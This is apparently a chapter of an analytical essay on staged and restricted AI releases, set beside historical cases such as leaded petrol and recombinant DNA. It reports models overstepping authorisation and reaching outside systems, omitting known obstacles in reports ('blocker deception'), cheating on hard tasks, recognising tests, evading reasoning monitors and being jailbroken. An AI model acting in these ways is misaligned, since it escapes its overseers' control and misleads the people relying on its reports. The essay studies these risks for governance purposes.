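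Users' wishes were a poor guide to GPT-4o's safety in other ways too. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some of the protesters had become attached to the model.

The same month, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversation. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides, and accused the company of rushing GPT-4o to market. OpenAI denied responsibility for the boy's death. The complaints give only the families' side, and a chatbot's part in a suicide is very hard to establish.

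In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so the figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. OpenAI also warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count. The public had been using ChatGPT for nearly three years before anyone outside the company saw an estimate.

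A much smaller stage could have revealed the problem. In a trial with 10,000 users, about 15 people a week would have shown signs of suicidal intent, enough for OpenAI to learn that people confide in a chatbot and to check how it answers them. Finding out whether a particular version makes things worse would have taken far more users. If a bad update raised the rate from 0.15% to 0.18%, OpenAI would expect 15 cases among 10,000 users on the old version and 18 among 10,000 on the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need about 250,000 users on each version to have a good chance of detecting the change. ChatGPT had more than enough users for that, but a two-week trial would still have missed any harm that builds up over months of conversation.

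OpenAI could also have done more without a public release, because it could have guessed that some users would be suicidal without having 800 million of them. It later worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the model's answers to people in distress and to judge the results.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the company repeated the experiment. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old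 flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

Willison, a software developer, pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to get attention, as people had said about GPT-2. But he thought Anthropic's caution was justified this time, partly because maintainers of widely used software were independently describing a surge in good, AI-written reports of flaws. Anthropic had measured its model's abilities, whereas OpenAI's caution in 2019 was based on worries about how people might use GPT-2.

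About 50 organisations that maintain important software got access to the model first, so that they could repair that software before attackers had a comparable model. This kind of stage gives defenders time, but it can't show how the public would use the model or whether people accept its risks, because the participating organisations are far from representative of the public.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and they could find them faster than anyone could check, report and repair them. The staged release revealed this bottleneck, which no test of the model alone could have shown. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It wrote that a general release would need much stronger safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other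 developer had built. It had already planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. For example, if the partners had 10,000 flaws to repair and fixed 1,000 a month, 4,000 would remain after six months, when a rival model without safeguards could appear. The length of this stage therefore depended on how fast competitors moved as well as on what Anthropic learned.

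In June the American government began to help decide who got access. OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the request of President Trump's administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Altman reportedly told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", as McNeal (2026) wrote in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. The request followed an executive order asking certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. The government also used an export control directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Approving customers one at a time doesn't set a safety standard, because it doesn't tell the next developer what its model has to achieve.

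### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it built the safeguards its framework requires at that level. A threshold the company had set beforehand thus changed what it did, as advocates of prior proof want. But OpenAI also judged whether the new safeguards were good enough.

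OpenAI's evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help. This was a big improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused 59%, but about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's refusals. If each attempt were independent, someone who made twelve would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, which should reduce that chance considerably.

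Another evaluation gave the models extremely hard or impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, a model that never tried to cheat in 100 such tests could still have a true rate of up to 3%.

Two days later, OpenAI began the release with businesses, to give them time to fix their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A smaller group of testers got the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at first and planned to adjust them.

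OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation and because of how it told users about its work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Seventeen months earlier, the company had released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. If that episode contributed to the decision to cancel, OpenAI had learned from staged release to rely more on testing before release.

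GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and it's hard to tell whether it met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed. According to OpenAI's findings, quoted in Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. That sounds a lot like one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a section on "blocker deception", which is apparently the company's name for this fault. Because OpenAI compared the model with GPT-6, the findings don't show whether it was better than the cancelled GPT-6.1 or whether OpenAI had lowered its standard.

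GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises a test can look safer than it is. Advocates of staged release can now argue that if models behave well only when they think they are being tested, a developer may have to watch them in real use to find out how they otherwise behave. But that requires monitoring that the model can't evade, and it exposes the public to any dangerous faults that appear.

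The stages have also become very short. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2, while GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks. The three big American laboratories all released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A months-long study of GPT-6 Astra's harms that began in September would probably have appeared after customers had moved to the next model.

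Anthropic has started to divide its customers into lasting groups. TecAdmin reports that the company sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and offers the same underlying model, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations it has verified. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model to everyone after nine months, but under Anthropic's arrangement the public may never get the most dangerous abilities, however well the first stage goes.

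Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the version before it. Developers easily learn when a model blocks harmless work because customers complain, but criminals who get dangerous help don't report it. A developer that adjusts its safeguards in response to feedback will therefore hear mostly from people who want them loosened, and has to look for evidence that they are too weak.

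### Harm to outsiders during closed testing

In 2026, models under test reached outsiders' computer systems in other cases besides the breach of Hugging Face. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%) with OpenAI and Anthropic models, though the rate in ordinary use may be much lower. The institute judged that some tasks had been difficult or impossible to complete as intended, which led some models to look for a way around the limits.

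People outside a closed release stage may also hear about accidents late, whereas customers who find a fault in a public product can warn each other. UA.News reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government systems, and that the authorities complained the company took almost three months to tell them.

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg. This protects outsiders, but it also gives the company less opportunity to see how the models behave online, and customers will want to connect the finished models to the internet. Restrictions that make a stage safe for outsiders can therefore also mean that it provides little evidence about the risks of release.

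### What experts expected staged deployment to do

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) used earlier research to list 27 measures that might reduce the risks of large general-purpose models, then invited 303 specialists to rate them. The specialists worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The survey asked how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. It also asked them to choose the ten measures that they thought would work best together.

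Only 76 people completed the survey, and just 8% of them worked in industry. Another 29 started it but did not finish. People who are worried about AI were probably more willing to finish a long questionnaire about its risks, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

Staged release was one of the 27 measures, but not one of the eight that Uuk and colleagues recommended as priorities. Those eight included independent audits before release, which 62% to 87% of respondents agreed would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. They also included risk assessments before release (70% to 86%) and reporting of accidents and near misses (70% to 91%). Accidents and near misses can be reported only after someone has used or tested the model, so the experts wanted both proof before release and learning from experience, with outsiders able to check.

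The written comments on staged deployment summarised by Uuk and colleagues were mixed. Several people liked that it could give early warning, show real effects on a small scale and leave time to adapt. Others said that some risks appear only with a larger or more varied group of users. The GPT-4o figures illustrate this, since a small trial could have found people in distress but could hardly have measured whether an update was making them worse. Uuk and colleagues don't report how many people made each point, so it isn't clear which view was more common.

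Respondents to the survey also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. No staged release has yet met all these conditions. OpenAI designed the stages for GPT-2 and GPT-4o and judged the results itself. Even in 2026, when the American government approved some customers, the review it asked for was voluntary. An expert who thought staged deployment would work under the survey's conditions might have little faith in it as practised so far.

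Some respondents pointed out that people with bad intentions could wait for the full release. This is a serious objection to OpenAI's release of GPT-2, because anyone who waited until November got the whole model. The objection is weaker for Mythos Preview, because attackers who wait for a similar model will find fewer flaws to exploit if the first partners have already repaired them. Waiting also won't give attackers the most dangerous abilities if the public version never includes them.

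Respondents also warned that a first stage could give false assurance if it missed a major risk. The following year, the people who tried the GPT-4o update before its launch seemed to like it.

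## When the harm cannot be undone

OpenAI could start withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update after three days because the model ran on the company's own computers. Other releases are much harder to take back. Lead from car exhausts stays in the soil, and people who copied a published file still have it. If the first stage of a release causes lasting harm like this, the developer may discover the problem too late to correct it.

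### When people can learn from a mistake

In the 1870s American farmers began to use inorganic pesticides, and beekeepers soon complained that the sprays were killing their bees. Fruit growers were sceptical, but they needed the bees to pollinate their trees. Entomologists enclosed a tree and some bees in a net and sprayed the tree as usual, and a large share of the bees died. By the 1890s farming experts were telling growers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming before spraying, and growers quickly took the advice.

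Growers could learn from this mistake because it met four conditions. They could survive it, since an orchard that loses its bees one spring can get new ones. The harm appeared soon, and the experiment with the net showed that the spray caused it. Growers could reverse the decision by spraying a few weeks later the next year.

If the harm takes decades to show, people keep adding to it while the product looks safe. If they can't trace the harm to its cause, they may blame something else and change the wrong thing. If they can't reverse the release, they learn what they should have done but still have to live with the result. A severe enough error may leave nobody to correct it.

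The story of the bees comes from *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), which examines why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. Morone and Woodhouse began by assuming that regulators had done a poor job, but found that trial and error had worked better than they expected. It worked even with pesticides, although learning was slow because persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to build up.

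Morone and Woodhouse still thought trial and error was a poor strategy for some dangers. Some trials cover the whole globe, so a single error can affect billions of people. Some damage is nearly permanent, such as poisoned groundwater that takes centuries to renew. There may also be too many possible hazards to monitor, since American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals. They concluded that society should first protect itself against the worst case, and only then use experience to adjust the protection. Wildavsky encouraged them while they were writing their book, though its advice is more cautious than his own.

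### Collingridge's dilemma

The dilemma David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is that people can change a technology easily only before they know what it will do. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but they could not foresee air pollution or lead in petrol. Decades later people could see these problems, but changing the car also meant changing the many other things that had developed around it.

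Because Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, he advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones that are easy to correct. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and they can soon repair it. The fruit growers met nearly the same conditions by luck, but Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that meet them. A company makes this kind of choice when it decides whether to run a model on its own servers or publish the weights.

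Croy objected that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 no carmaker could have set a sensible budget for monitoring air pollution. Collingridge's advice is therefore useful only if some prediction is possible, in which case the dilemma is less severe than he claimed. Croy thought most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and full knowledge. For example, people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the petrol car in 1908. He wanted developers to pursue some corrigible options, without insisting that every option be corrigible.

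His objection weakens Collingridge's general rule more than it helps a developer about to do something permanent. Even a developer with no idea what harm a published file will do knows that it can't get the file back.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* also finds the dilemma overstated. A new machine often does harm in a familiar way, because it burns fuel or emits gases that scientists already understand. Regulators in rich countries have usually started late and then caught up. But the article counts this as success only where the natural environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

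### A century of leaded petrol

In 1921 chemists at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol improved an engine's performance, according to Chemistry World. Companies began adding it to fuel the next year. Workers who handled the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the medical evidence, reports that most of those affected had convulsions and five died. Production stopped briefly and then resumed.

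Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about everyone else. In a speech on 21 April 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation". The federal government held a hearing the following month, and companies went on selling the fuel.

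Henderson was right. By the 1970s almost all the petrol in the world contained lead. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* gives an average of 2.2 grams of lead per American gallon before 1970. Americans burned 89 billion gallons in 1970, so their cars used nearly a kilogram of lead for every person in the country.

The US Environmental Protection Agency made petrol stations sell unleaded fuel from 1974. The average lead content of leaded petrol fell to about 1 gram per gallon in 1981 and below 0.1 grams in 1987. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes this as the first successful federal attempt to regulate lead in petrol, half a century after scientists had raised the question. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with high levels of lead in their blood fell by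 98%. Most of that fall probably came from the change in petrol, though less lead in food and paint also contributed. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after the fuel was introduced, according to the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021).

An official at UNEP called leaded petrol a huge mistake, "even if people may not have known it at the time". Collingridge was correct that nobody could have foreseen the problem in 1908, before anyone had thought of the additive. But by 1925, within three years of leaded petrol going on sale, a scientist named Henderson had warned of the harm, and stopping it would still have been fairly easy. He lacked proof, and the companies could keep selling without showing that the petrol was safe.

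A staged release of leaded petrol would probably not have helped much. If one city had tried the fuel for two years, few drivers would have fallen ill in any obvious way, and the harms doctors now attribute to lead, such as lower intelligence in children and heart disease in adults, have many other causes. The trial could have worked only if doctors had measured the lead in people's blood, both there and in a city without the fuel. Once nearly every car burned it, hardly anyone was left to compare with. A developer who expects slow harm therefore has a good reason to keep some people out of the early stages.

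The phase-out of leaded petrol also shows that withdrawing a technology may undo only part of its harm. The lead in children's blood fell quickly once the fuel was gone, but people whose brains it had damaged in the 1960s did not recover.

### Gene splicing after Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert genes from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. He cancelled the experiment after other scientists pointed out that a laboratory worker might swallow the bacteria and start an epidemic of an unknown disease. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone the most worrying experiments of this kind, known as recombinant DNA research, and they did. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to keep the moratorium and to do all other such experiments under safety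 guidelines.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned six types of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms outdoors. They sorted the rest by hazard and required stronger containment, such as airlocks and systems to decontaminate the air, for the more dangerous ones. Researchers doing dangerous work also had to use bacteria weakened so that they couldn't survive outside the laboratory, because escaped bacteria normally multiply, which makes an escape hard to reverse.

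Scientists then tested whether the precautions were necessary. In several studies volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the usual laboratory bacteria, and all the bacteria died within days. Researchers also tested the stools of 64 laboratory workers over two years and never found the strain. By the rule of three, up to about 5% of such workers could still have been carrying it, so that study proves little on its own. The NIH also paid for a deliberate attempt to make the bacteria dangerous, in which researchers put a virus's DNA into them and gave them to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus itself would have. A few critics replied that this case was a new route to disease.

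The NIH loosened its rules in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, until it no longer banned any type of experiment. Morone and Woodhouse consider this the best example they found of how to handle a possible catastrophe. Researchers began cautiously, tested how great the danger was and relaxed the precautions as the results came in. Altman promised to follow the same order with AI in 2026.

The scientists who declared the research safe wanted to get on with it, and the NIH both funded and regulated the work. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest played some part. But they point out that the Atomic Energy Commission also funded and regulated its field, and nuclear scientists still disagreed in public for years.

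They think the main difference was that biologists could safely test the disaster scenario. Nobody can learn the risk of a meltdown by melting a large reactor. In 1985 engineers in Idaho deliberately cut off the coolant to a small reactor and learned something about the radioactive material that escapes. But a meltdown can happen in many ways, so even several full-scale tests might have revealed little about the risk. The Asilomar approach works best when a small, contained experiment resembles the accident that people fear.

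### The European rule on modified organisms

The European Union's law on genetically modified organisms, Directive 2001/18/EC, sets out a similar "step by step" principle. Developers may reduce an organism's containment and increase the scale of its release only gradually, and only if an evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next one will be safe for people and the environment. A modified maize might go from a greenhouse to a small plot, then to larger field trials and finally to market.

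This is staged release with the burden of proof on the developer at every stage. A season without apparent problems on the small plot isn't enough to justify the next stage if nobody checked whether the maize had crossed with neighbouring plants. The principle governs the order of the steps but doesn't specify how much harm would be too much.

*Technology Governance* identifies the same gap in recommendations on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. The recommendations call for testing in phases, with criteria that researchers set beforehand for moving to the next phase, but they have no detailed requirements for the environmental or social outcome. Gene drives are also a hard case for any step-by-step rule because the first small outdoor release may also be the full release. A farmer can plough up a trial plot, but a few hundred mosquitoes carrying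 a gene that nearly all their offspring inherit might spread it across a border.

### Fewer users and the same catastrophe

A small first release limits harm that grows with the number of users. If a chatbot's advice injures one user in 10,000 each year, the developer should expect one injury a year among its first 10,000 users, compared with 10,000 a year among 100 million.

Now suppose each user has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using the chatbot to start an epidemic that kills a million people. With 100 million users, the chance of an epidemic is about 10% a year. With 10,000 users, it is one in 100,000. The smaller release makes an epidemic far less likely, but if one happens it still kills a million people, most of whom never used the chatbot.

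On average, the smaller release reduces deaths from the epidemic by the same factor as injuries from bad advice, but the two cases differ greatly in what the developer can learn. Injuries will start to appear as the number of users grows, while there is still time to fix the advice. A year without an epidemic among 10,000 users is almost certain whether or not the danger is real, so it is very little evidence of safety. By the rule of three, it rules out only a chance above three in 10,000 per user, which is 300,000 times the true chance.

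To rule out a one-in-a-billion chance per user per year of causing an epidemic, the developer would need three billion years of use without one, or 30 years with 100 million users. If the chance were that high, an epidemic would be 95% likely in that time. The developer can get this evidence only by exposing everyone to the risk of the disaster that the evidence is meant to rule out.

Choosing who gets access can help more than limiting how many people get it. If the first 10,000 users all work for organisations that the developer has checked, few of them will want to start an epidemic, so each user is less likely to cause one. Neither measure reduces dangers that don't depend on users. For example, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a test, and having fewer customers would not have prevented it.

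### Weights that nobody can recall

In 2022 Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, letting people use the model on hosted servers before it released the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman, who thinks developers who stage a release need to guard against such leaks. The leak ended the first stage before anyone could have learned much from it.

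Solaiman thinks that downloads are hard to track, and that restricting them to approved researchers is unreliable because researchers share with each other. Such restrictions still make abuse somewhat harder. So does the size of the largest models, which ordinary computers can't run, but companies and public projects are making the necessary machines easier to get.

A period of hosted use without incident is also weak evidence that a model will be safe once its weights are published, because people who download it can remove its safeguards. OpenAI accepts that before sharing weights, a developer should consider how a malicious person could modify the model, including by training it further. To test something closer to the version criminals would use, the developer could remove the safeguards itself in a secure setting before publication and measure what the model can then do.

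Developers can still publish weights in stages by starting with weaker models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But each release is permanent, so developers can only make corrections in the next one.

Even releasing a hosted model is less reversible than it looks. Little more than a year after GPT-4o's release, people already depended on it, as Collingridge would have expected, and their protests made OpenAI bring it back. Switching off a model also doesn't erase what people have learned from it, which could include how to make a pathogen.

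### Whether one model's record applies to the next

A developer about to take a permanent step has to rely on what it learned from earlier models. OpenAI argues that this works because each model is only somewhat more capable than the last. Experience with GPT-2 gives this view some support, because researchers learned from studying a weak model to look for the covert influence operations that later used much stronger models.

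But that work didn't tell them how much misuse to expect, and the other side has better evidence on this question. Claude Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many working attacks on the Firefox browser as Anthropic's previous model. Someone who had watched the earlier model for a year would have seen almost no successful attacks and might reasonably have concluded the danger was small.

Both sides can be right if they are measuring different things. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and a model has to get all of them right:

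| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The model improves steadily at each step of the attack, but its success rate for the whole attack rises nearly sixtyfold. A developer that releases all four versions gets some warning because attacks become more common with each release. A developer that skips from the first version to the last gets almost no warning unless it has been testing the individual steps.

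Developers' choices therefore partly determine how continuous progress is. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends controls that include incremental scale-up, staged release and independent audits. Smaller steps make each model a better guide to the next, but they also take longer, and a company may not want to accept the delay while its competitors take larger steps.

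Small steps help less if the model behaves well only because it is too weak to get away with misbehaving. An employee who has never been left alone with the till may have a spotless record, but that record is weak evidence of her honesty. Similarly, a model that can't evade its monitors provides little evidence about how a later one will behave when it can. This concern is already relevant, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests. Experience with earlier models is a fairly good guide to which harms are possible, a poor guide to how large they will be, and possibly no guide at all to how a model will act once it can escape notice. Before a permanent release, a developer needs fresh evidence about the model it is releasing.

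### Comparing a release with what rivals have released

Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. This can be sensible. If a rival has published the weights of a model that helps people make a pathogen, refusing the same help on a hosted model won't stop a determined criminal but will frustrate legitimate biologists.

Small increases in risk can compound when every developer compares its new model only with the models already released. Suppose existing models create a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and each company allows itself to release any model that raises that chance by no more than a tenth. If the first release adds the full tenth, the chance rises to 1.1 in 1,000, which becomes the baseline for the next release. After 25 such releases, the chance is about one in 90 a year, nearly 11 times the original, even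 though every model met the standard. If three companies each released a model every eleven weeks, this would take less than two years.

This is a form of bootstrapping, in which the last company's release sets the level of risk that people supposedly tolerate. The public has had little time to decide whether it tolerates that risk. Each company also treats its rivals' releases as something it can't change, even though those rivals will point to its release in turn.

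The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows a limited form of this reasoning. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic reserved a similar right in the October 2024 version of its policy, reasoning that it would add little risk. It promised that if it used this right, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate it.

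OpenAI's conditions would slow the rise in risk, since the company couldn't lower its safeguards quietly. But the promise to keep stronger safeguards than a rival requires little if the rival's are weak, and almost any safeguard would satisfy it if the rival has none. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the overall risk has meaningfully increased, and a series of small increases could each look negligible.

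Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers set risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks. But a threshold for each model wouldn't limit the total risk, because 25 models could each meet it. A regulator could instead cap the combined risk from all models, say at one in 1,000 a year. Once existing models had used up that allowance, a company could release a new one only if someone withdrew an old one or made it safer. That might work for hosted models, but models with published weights would use up part of the allowance permanently.

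## Whether closed, centralised development is undemocratic

A regulator that capped the combined risk from all AI models would have to keep some of them from the public and decide who could use those. Some critics worry more about that decision than about the models. They think a technology this powerful shouldn't belong to a small, unelected group, however careful the group is.

### Howard on the imbalance of power

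Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made this case against a proposal to license the most capable models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) starts from the fact that these models are general-purpose tools, like computers or pens. No developer can guarantee that nobody will do harm with one. If the law requires that guarantee, the developer has to keep the model to itself and offer the public a narrow, filtered service such as a chat window.

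The developer's own staff still have the full model. They can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders can, so their lead grows. Howard thinks that if AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, the people with full access could become more powerful than any state, including those meant to regulate them.

Howard also doubts that a closed model would stay closed. It is a file of numbers that someone can steal through bribery or blackmail, and many large companies could afford to train their own, which would have cost about $100 million in 2023. Only people who couldn't afford to build a model and were unwilling to steal one would go without. Licensing would also give an "undemocratic licensing board" the final say over who may build the technology. Howard would rather regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and let anyone have the models.

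Events have partly supported his view on leaks. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but a week later anyone could download them (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. The group apparently could use the model but did not obtain a copy, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

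Other parts of Howard's argument are less convincing now. Developing a model can cause harm, as the breach of Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing shows, though Howard wrote that it can't because a model does nothing until someone uses it. His remedy of publishing the weights also works only if defenders gain at least as much as attackers. He is right that most people would use a powerful model to create and protect things, and that might be enough to counter spam. It might not be enough to counter a new pathogen, because thousands of well-meaning biologists could need months to produce a vaccine, while the attacker has to succeed only once.

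Howard warned that bad regulation can take decades to undo. To support this, he quoted a passage comparing the rapid deployment of AI tools to leaded petrol, but that comparison is at least as good an argument against early release. Unlike a licensing law, which a legislature can repeal, published weights cannot be recalled.

### Kokotajlo on secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries more about who knows a model exists than about who may use it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), he guesses that AI companies typically announce a new ability three to nine months after developing it. He expects that gap to grow once AI does most of the research, since fewer employees will need to know. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether a superhuman system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and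 White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

Kokotajlo thinks this would be unsafe, because people in a hurry who want good news could easily miss a fault, especially if the system was capable enough to hide it. He also thinks it would be unjust even if the system worked perfectly. The group in charge might ask the system how to avoid standing trial for risks they had taken earlier or, in the worst case, how to take over the government. Telling the president wouldn't solve the problem, because he expects that a president who knew the secret would regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

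His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists feared that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere, and they settled the question among themselves with calculations. Officials kept the project secret from Congress, partly because they feared losing its funding, but the Soviet Union found out about it. Harry Truman, the elected vice-president, received a full briefing only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. An elected government controlled the project throughout, but voters and most of their representatives had very little influence over it.

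Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could in any case. He wants companies to publish their best internal test results, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and publish a safety case that their own employees may criticise freely. He isn't asking for public release, and none of these measures would give terrorists the weights or require a company to sell the model, so he objects to secret development rather than to closed development as such.

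He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and that the same few people would still make the decisions, only in front of a large and well-informed audience. The audience would probably catch many technical mistakes, but it couldn't overrule the people making the decisions.

### Four things people call democratisation

Howard and Kokotajlo both criticise concentrated power, but Howard wants everyone to have the technology, while Kokotajlo wants everyone to be able to watch it. Seger and colleagues found that people who talk about "democratising" AI mean at least four things by it. They may want more people to use AI, help develop it, share in the profits, or influence decisions about all three, which is the democratisation of governance.

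An arrangement can achieve one of these without the others:

| Arrangement | Use | Development | Profits | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company offers its chatbot to everyone | Yes | Hardly | Only if it shares them | No |
| A company publishes the weights | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| A company keeps the model to itself | No | No | Only if it shares them | No |
| An elected government runs a closed project | No | No | Possibly, through public spending | Yes, if representatives are informed and can refuse |

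A company that publishes a model's weights makes that choice for everybody, and later voters can't reverse it, even though publishing seems like the most democratic option. Seger and colleagues therefore treat governance as the most important sense of democratisation. They point out that democracies already restrict medicines and dangerous laboratories because people want them to. The Australians who said they would delay advanced AI by ten years to make it safer were asking for less access, and it would hardly be undemocratic for a government to agree.

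Restricting access to a tool also doesn't have to restrict its benefits. Software that discovers drugs can also discover poisons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research have much use for it. If only a few licensed laboratories could use the software but everyone could get the resulting medicines, the public would lose very little.

A closed project under elected control could therefore be democratic in the sense that Seger and colleagues care about, but the Manhattan Project shows that formal elected control guarantees little. An elected government also answers only to its own country's voters. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and a catastrophe from an American project would affect people in other countries too. An international body like MAGIC would spread control among its member states, but some of those states might not be democracies, and voters could not remove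 its director.

### Asking permission

A company can release a product to everyone without asking for their consent. In a 2024 Vox essay, *AI companies are trying to build god. Shouldn't they get our permission first?*, the journalist Sigal Samuel argued that companies hoping to transform everybody's life need this consent. She rejected the reply that people gave it by flocking to ChatGPT, because using one product doesn't mean agreeing to whatever the company builds next.

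Altman accepts part of this. The first of the principles he published in April 2026 is that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not only by AI laboratories. He grouped this promise with a promise to give everyone access to AI, under the heading of democratisation, but widening access does not make those decisions more democratic.

Because individual consent would give everyone a veto, Ibo van de Poel's framework for experiments on society, which reached its final published form in 2016, replaces it with something weaker. It lists 16 conditions for a responsible experiment, and four of them take over much of the work of consent:

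- The people exposed know about the experiment.
- Democratically legitimate bodies have approved it.
- The people exposed can influence how it starts, runs and stops.
- They can withdraw.

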